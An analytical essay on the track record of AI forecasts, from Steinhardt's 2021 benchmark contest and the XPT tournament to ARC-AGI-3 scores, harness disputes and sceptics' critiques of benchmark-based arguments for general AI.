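OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss because it had already trained smaller models in the same way. Most forecasters have no such models, so they rely on past scores and their own judgment. Since 2021 several groups have recorded such forecasts with probabilities, so we can check them against what happened. Most were too low, especially in mathematics.

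### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast progress on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition problems that his own group had assembled, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. They gave a probability distribution for each date, so Steinhardt could check whether the result fell within the range they thought likely.

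Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and found the last figure hard to believe. These were the results after one year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
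|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

By 2022, the MATH score was already within two points of the forecast for 2025. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If such ranges are accurate, a result should fall outside about one time in ten, and the chance of two or more misses on four independent questions is about 5%. These questions weren't fully independent, though, because a better language model tends to score higher on both exams. The one benchmark that improved more slowly than expected measured resistance to deliberate attack, and the superhuman Go programs also turned out to be vulnerable to such attacks.

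The MATH error was so large partly because of chance. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If it had waited a day, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasters should have allowed for a jump, because researchers had tried very few models on MATH. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

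The contest also had practical faults. Participants earned only about $80 per benchmark on average, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and that forecast had no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt made in July 2022 for June 2023 with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters, whose median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July, were again much too low.

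Steinhardt's reasoning also held up fairly well. He had listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as better prompts for step-by-step working and training on more mathematical text, and thought they might add 14 points together. The actual gain was 19. He had forgotten that developers would also train their larger models on more data.

Some forecasters corrected their mistake within a year, but others overcorrected. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, nearly seven points too high.

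### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier competitions, mostly about politics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes four stages of discussion over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

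By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
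| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists did better on AI, but still gave these outcomes an average probability of only about 25%. Some superforecasters may not have been following the field closely. In the first stage, which ran until around July 2022, they were 95% confident that the best MATH score in 2024 would be at most 55%, according to Steinhardt. Minerva had already reached 50.3%.

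The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said that the company's model had worked under the students' rules, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language.

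Christiano and Yudkowsky had discussed the same event in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's estimate of the chance of gold by 2025 as 8%, and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano said Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if AI won gold, because 16% is twice 8%. Someone who had trusted both men equally before the win should afterward give two-to-one odds that Yudkowsky understands AI progress better. This is a fairly small change, and Yudkowsky, like Christiano, had thought that AI probably wouldn't win gold in time.

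Christiano had given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and in 2025 neither company's model did. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about progress because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved before. If the organisers had chosen one more problem of that difficulty, both models might have missed gold with the same ability, so forecasting a medal partly means forecasting how hard the exam will be.

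### From FrontierMath to the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI and expected human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The forecast was also almost exactly right for RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks. It was too low for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity tasks (forecast 62%, result 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs (forecast 88%, result 80.9%).

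The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored 24%, so people who answered later had already seen much of the year's improvement. People who underestimated Cybench scores often reasoned that the benchmark was hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on it, rather than extending the existing trend.

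Progress was faster still on Tier 4, the hardest group of FrontierMath problems. According to the Chinese news site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43 in that time, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes can't account for much of the rise.

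Many experts still expect too little progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded in 2026 that the median expert was probably substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a January prediction by its writer, who follows AI closely, that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-year she thought she had been wrong, although the case turned out to be ambiguous.

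Olympiad and FrontierMath problems have known answers, but the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, is still unproven. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that it was "obviously not" clear that an AI-generated proof was on the horizon (quoted in Willison 2025). He noted that olympiad contestants spend an hour and a half on a problem, while good research takes months or years.

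On 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's remark, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he says is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, developed with Claude over about six weeks. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out a crucial part of the argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge is not yet an expert in the parts Claude contributed.

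The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Lean can confirm that the argument proves the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the reviewers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the one in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and then ran the proof through several separate checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Lean and Mathlib organisations as having "full confidence" in the proof. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

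The organisations certified only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge says his method also proves a generalised version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, considers an award only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

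Other results from the autumn are less certain. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that those without them could contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in late November that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, and that the company also claimed to have settled VP versus VNP, a major question about the difficulty of computing polynomials. These claims still need the outside checking that the original Riemann proof received.

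A year earlier, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had recorded a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. If the probability were the same in each of the fifteen years, it would be about 6% per year. The experts were right that it would probably happen, but it happened with most of the fifteen years remaining.

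### Forecasts that came too early

People have also expected far too much of AI. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a program that does well on a test set may do worse with a different hospital's machines or patients.

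Forecasters in the persuasion tournament made similar errors outside AI. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

These examples suggest that forecasters underestimate progress on tests with clear answers and expect a technology to work reliably and cheaply in the world sooner than it does. But there are exceptions. AI Digest's forecasters predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, but the companies' revenue also grew much faster than the two- or threefold a year many forecasters had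 assumed.

### How the arrival dates moved

AI Impacts has run several large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labour, meaning that such machines could do every occupation. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

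| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast of when machines could do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT appeared between the last two surveys. Researchers' published answers are also often out of date. The 2023 survey did not appear in a journal until October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues still treat it as the latest large survey in 2026.

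The difference between the columns is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the economic deployment that full automation would also require. But the survey's instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps people asked about occupations imagine replacing a particular surgeon or teacher, while "every task" remains abstract.

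Even with the same definition, people's estimates depend on how the question is framed. A survey can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance that AI will arrive within, say, twenty years. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both, but Sarma and colleagues report that such changes in framing move the estimated date by ten to fifteen years. Many of the answers are probably rough impressions, because people who had worked out a date from evidence would be unlikely to change it so easily.

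A survey's answer options can also limit which forecasts respondents can give. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* criticises a question that asked respondents to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The question had no "none of these" option, so respondents who expected less progress than in the slow scenario could not say so.

Metaculus defines its "first general AI system" by a list of tests instead of a general description. The system must pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. A system that could do most office work might fail because of the car, while one that passed might be unable to manage a long project or have an original scientific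 idea. Metaculus's AI forecasters also seem unusually interested in AI, which may make their dates earlier than other groups'.

Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on Metaculus shrank from fifty years to five by 2025. In July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a median of October 2032, slightly over six years away. The median for "weakly general AI", which has easier tests and doesn't require a robot, was August 2028. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the stricter definition gave only a 25% chance of arrival by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT was released, so the two groups' forecasts may differ partly because Metaculus users had newer information.

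The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

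These dates are conditional on arrival by 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. An 80% chance of arrival by 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 imply about a 40% chance of arrival by 2050. The overall chance would reach 50% around 2057, assuming that the experts' separate median answers can be combined.

Different definitions explain much of the gap between Metaculus's forecast of 2032 and the panel's forecast of 2050, but probably not all of it. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different conclusions. None of these questions is about superintelligence, which would require even more capable systems.

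### Whether the bias can be corrected

The record on benchmarks looks more like a correctable bias than complete unpredictability. After the first bad year, Steinhardt and Metaculus made good forecasts, and AI Digest's participants did fairly well in 2025. In the persuasion tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but neither the individuals nor their median beat a simple extension of the current trend. Many of the 38 questions favored the trend because they concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Still, forecasters of AI scores should have a good reason for departing from the trend.

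Forecasters would do better to give more probability to large jumps, especially on a new benchmark where few people have tried to do well, than to add a fixed number of points. The median MATH forecast was 38 points too low in 2022, but the Metaculus median for 2023 was almost seven points too high, so a fixed addition would have made the 2023 forecast worse. Forecasters can test a correction to benchmark forecasts every year, which they cannot do with an arrival date.

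We also can't simply trust the arrival dates of whoever predicts benchmarks best. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Some people expect slow arrival because they think scores will rise slowly. Others, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expect scores to rise quickly but think they are a poor measure of the distance to general AI. A rapid rise in scores would be evidence against the first view but hardly any evidence against Erdil's. In the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions likewise had no significant correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

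Benchmark results can still change a forecast arrival date if the forecaster has connected the two in advance. Christiano wrote before 2025 that gold at the olympiad would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. This doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. Even after the medal, his figures left about a 60% chance that transformative AI would come after 2040 or never.

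## The ARC puzzles and the question of general ability

Others argued before Erdil that scores can rise quickly without bringing general AI much closer. In 2017 Rodney Brooks listed confusing performance with competence among the common mistakes in predictions about AI. If someone tells you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, you can assume they also know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that people can't eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either.

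People often describe success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that this assumes the two lie on one continuum. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that, by this reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a moon landing.

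Both arguments give forecasters reason to avoid a bad inference, but neither helps them recognise real progress. Today's language models can answer Brooks's frisbee questions. A critic who would dismiss this, or any other result, as only more performance isn't predicting anything. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to turn the objection into something measurable.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

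In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how little knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at new tasks. In simplified form,

intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over a wide range of tasks. The less a task resembles anything the system has met before, the more difficult the generalisation. Chollet's full formula expresses these quantities through the lengths of computer programs, which makes it precise but impossible to calculate exactly.

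Developers can increase a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or giving it more practice, and the formula divides by both. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed the equivalent of about 300 years of play, according to Carey's figures. A human professional who reaches a lower level after fifteen years has used a twentieth of that experience. If we set aside what each knew beforehand, the professional may well have shown more intelligence in learning Go, despite playing it worse.

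### What an ARC puzzle looks like

Chollet published his paper with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

One of the public puzzles has green squares on a black background. In one pair, the green squares form a closed loop, and the only change is that the black squares inside it turn yellow. In another pair, some green lines leave a gap, and the black squares behind them stay black. This rules out colouring every black square that lies between two green ones, so the rule must be to fill only the areas that green encloses completely. The final grid contains new shapes, and the solver has to decide which of them are closed.

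The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is, how to count and what it means for one thing to be inside another. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that developers could not train on them. Two people who tried a secret set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### From 0% to o3

For several years AI systems did badly on ARC. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying many combinations of hand-written operations. GPT-3 solved none, and in 2024 the far more capable GPT-4o solved about 5%. Language models' exam scores rose much more than their ARC scores over that time, which supported Chollet's view that exams measured something other than the ability to learn.

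In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started ARC Prize, which began as a competition with more than $1 million in prizes and later became a foundation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry that year scored 55.5% under a tight limit on compute.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute. At the higher setting, the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize first estimated that this setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle, and later perhaps $30,000, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The version OpenAI released in April 2025 used much less compute and scored 53% at its medium setting.

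Chollet, who had often criticised language models, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a system can solve ARC puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and that o3 did so at great expense. With most other problems, no one can test a solution in advance. The argument about expense was reasonable in January 2025 but soon weakened. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the same test at what Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls a negligible cost per task.

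### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. A puzzle may now combine several rules, apply a rule only in certain contexts, or include a key that shows what each shape stands for. These changes make it harder to succeed by trying combinations of simple operations. Between two and ten ordinary people tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it, so a typical person would probably score well below 100%.

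The best models began at about 3%. By the end of the year, the winner of the open competition had reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% at $2.20, according to ARC Prize. Poetiq, a company that added its own software to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 54% at about $30. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

Models went from 3% to 90% on the harder test in about sixteen months, whereas the first test had lasted more than five years. This was partly because reasoning models already existed when the second test appeared. Companies had also begun to report ARC scores at model launches, which gave them a reason to improve those scores.

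### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 simple computer games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, explains that nobody tells the player the rules or the objective. The player has to try actions, see what changes, infer what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In the earlier versions, the examples contained all the information the solver needed.

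The scoring is also different. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The human figure at launch was the second-best result among ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

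These were the scores on ARC Prize's standard test:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The squared formula makes the rise look more sudden than the improvement behind it, much as strict scoring did in Schaeffer's examples. A model that goes from taking ten times as many actions as a human to taking five times as many gains only three points, while one that goes from twice as many to the same number gains seventy-five. But the formula can't explain the whole rise, because in spring the models usually failed to finish the games.

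In July, when the record was 7.8%, Alberto remarked that anyone extrapolating in the usual way would expect models to saturate the test by the end of the year. An exponential curve through the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached 100% in less than three months, a little too fast for the standard test but not absurd. A curve through the March and April scores would have been almost flat. The trend was therefore fairly informative, but it appeared only two months before Astra's result.

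### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a second score for the model, 99.9%, on the same hidden games. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information it retains.

With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each step. With the second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, Astra keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software summarizes long games so that the model can continue from the summary. OpenAI offers both features to any developer. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning was switched off, compared with 62.7% at maximum reasoning with the standard harness. It should have had little reasoning to preserve when reasoning was off, so much of the gain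 probably came from having a better record of the game.

The dispute had begun two months earlier. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3%, compared with 7.8% on the official test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers but rejected harnesses containing knowledge of the benchmark.

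His distinction matters because people can put the solution into the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had built a harness by hand, and 0% on a game they had not prepared for. ARC Prize also built a harness with as much human insight as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists that harness at 95.3% on the public games. The high scores mostly reflect the work of the people who wrote the harnesses.

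The best Astra score to use depends on what a forecaster wants to know. The Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what the system can do, since people also remember their recent thoughts. The standard harness is better for measuring change because it tests every company's model the same way. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different setups. On the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's settings, the ratio is about 2.6, but that comparison is rough because OpenAI tested the older model itself.

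### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets the efficiency requirement on these games, at least if efficiency means the number of actions. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that they did not.

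People still learn the games more cheaply. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a small bonus for each one completed. Astra's 99.9% score cost at least $170 a game, since 25 of the 135 games are public and the hidden set can have held at most 110.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the first half of the definition requires the ability to acquire any skill. Every ARC game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, unlike starting a business or a research project. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It nevertheless describes Astra as a step change in what AI systems can do, and it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement for the next version.

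A supporter of short timelines could complain that researchers keep changing the goal. The ARC-AGI-3 paper partly supports this complaint, since it describes the benchmark's purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, which changes as AI improves. If researchers always choose tasks that AI can't yet do, the newest test will always make AI look weak. But it would be strong evidence of AGI if they eventually couldn't find any tasks that ordinary people do easily and AI can't.

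The episode also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that no event before AGI will work as a fire alarm. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as such an alarm, and reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI. In less than six months, scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on the other. OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era, while Knoop said the evidence was lacking. If this was an alarm, experts still disagreed after it, so the episode supports Yudkowsky's claim better than the example of Go did.

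### Whether the test still measures general ability

Once a company trains its models on similar puzzles, the same score is weaker evidence of general ability. In Chollet's formula, such training adds to the system's experience and makes the remaining generalisation easier. ARC Prize can count the actions a model takes during a game, but not how many games it was trained on.

Models had clearly been trained on ARC material by 2025. ARC Prize gives them the coloured grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that one of Google's models still matched the numbers to the correct colours in its reasoning. The model recognised the type of puzzle, even though the secret puzzles themselves may not have leaked.

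Claude Opus 5 was the first leading Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with one on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 and roughly tied with Anthropic's Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, although he can't tell what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain on ARC-AGI-3 to better logical reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

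Astra's other results were uneven too. It scored 61 at launch on an index of many tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did worse than its predecessor on some tests of long documents and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis then introduced a harder version of the index, so the old one may have been too easy to separate the best models. Still, an eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 would be a poor guide to how much Astra had improved at everything else.

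The scores are still meaningful, because Astra could not have memorised the hidden games and had to discover the rules of each one. It showed that it could learn short, self-contained puzzle games about as efficiently as people do, which no AI system could do in March.

The first scores on a new version of ARC-AGI are probably the most informative about models' general ability, because developers have not yet had time to prepare for it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026 but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later. The scoring rules exaggerate the difference, but skill at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles evidently did little to help the model with ARC-AGI-3's games. Chollet's objection would be much weaker if the leading models did well on the next version within a week of its release.

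### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly 2 megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves. This is about as much data as the 30 trillion tokens of text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. In late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

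One can object that most of what a child sees is repetitive, so bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence. But the ARC games provide the best reply to LeCun's claim that language models have no model of the world and can't plan. Astra wrote down the objects in each game and how they interacted, in a compact notation of its own, and used this model to plan sequences of moves. LeCun can answer that a small grid with exact rules is nothing like a kitchen, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether Astra could cope with one, but this is a narrower claim than saying that language models can't plan.

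He has also made a mathematical argument that, like Schaeffer's, multiplies probabilities. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that can't be corrected, an answer of 10,000 tokens will almost never be right. Yet reasoning models often write chains of this length and reach correct answers. He assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards models for noticing and correcting mistakes.

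### Marcus on reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models remain unreliable because they depend too much on similarity to their training data. In June 2025 he drew attention to a study by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models could solve it with a few discs but not with eight, which takes 255 moves, although a short program can solve it with any number of discs.

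Reliability has improved since then, but remains a problem. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. This rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so Astra gave a false answer to about half of those instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's own test gave a rate of 4.2%, but two Stanford researchers complained that the company had not even published the number of questions.

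One reply to Marcus is that an unreliable system is enough wherever something else can check its work. The proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs, so a model that fails often can still prove a theorem. This reply is strong for mathematics and much of programming, where progress has been fastest, but weak for legal advice or company strategy.

Marcus also believes that neural networks need help from symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and programs. In July 2025 he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him because they did better when they could run code. Astra's results partly support him. In a separate experiment that allowed it to run code, it wrote maze solvers and other tools for each game. But engineers did not build these tools in, and Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard harness using only its notes.

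### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI abilities may continue to improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effects will still take decades, as they did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned buildings and reorganised work, which took almost forty years. AI likewise has to go from a new method to a useful product, then to wide adoption, with delays at each stage. They also point out that passing the bar exam is poor evidence of being able to do a lawyer's job, since the daily work of a lawyer is not answering exam questions.

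AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than this comparison might suggest, but it can do so while most organisations change slowly. A more serious objection is that superintelligence may not depend on the rest of the economy adopting AI. A company can use AI for its own research as soon as it has trained a model, without persuading hospitals or law firms to reorganise. If that research then produces much better AI, slow adoption elsewhere will delay the benefits of AI more than its development.

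Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks too, especially where experiments take time or involve people. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful concept, and prefer to ask how much power people give to AI systems. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to predict an economic transformation directly from benchmark scores, but it doesn't show how soon an AI system could meet Bostrom's definition.

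### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Several specific predictions have failed. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering questions about this correctly within about a year. Marcus wrote the same year that deep learning was hitting a wall. He has since defended the phrase by pointing to reliability, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have expected far less than an olympiad gold medal in 2025. ARC Prize expected people to stay more efficient than AI at learning the games, but that held for less than six months.

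The sceptics have done better when they warned against reading too much into a score. KataGo was superhuman at Go but still lost to amateurs. Models that did well on ARC-AGI-2 began near zero on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra still invents answers. These cases support Brooks and Chollet, but they show only that a gap existed at the time, and some gaps closed within months.

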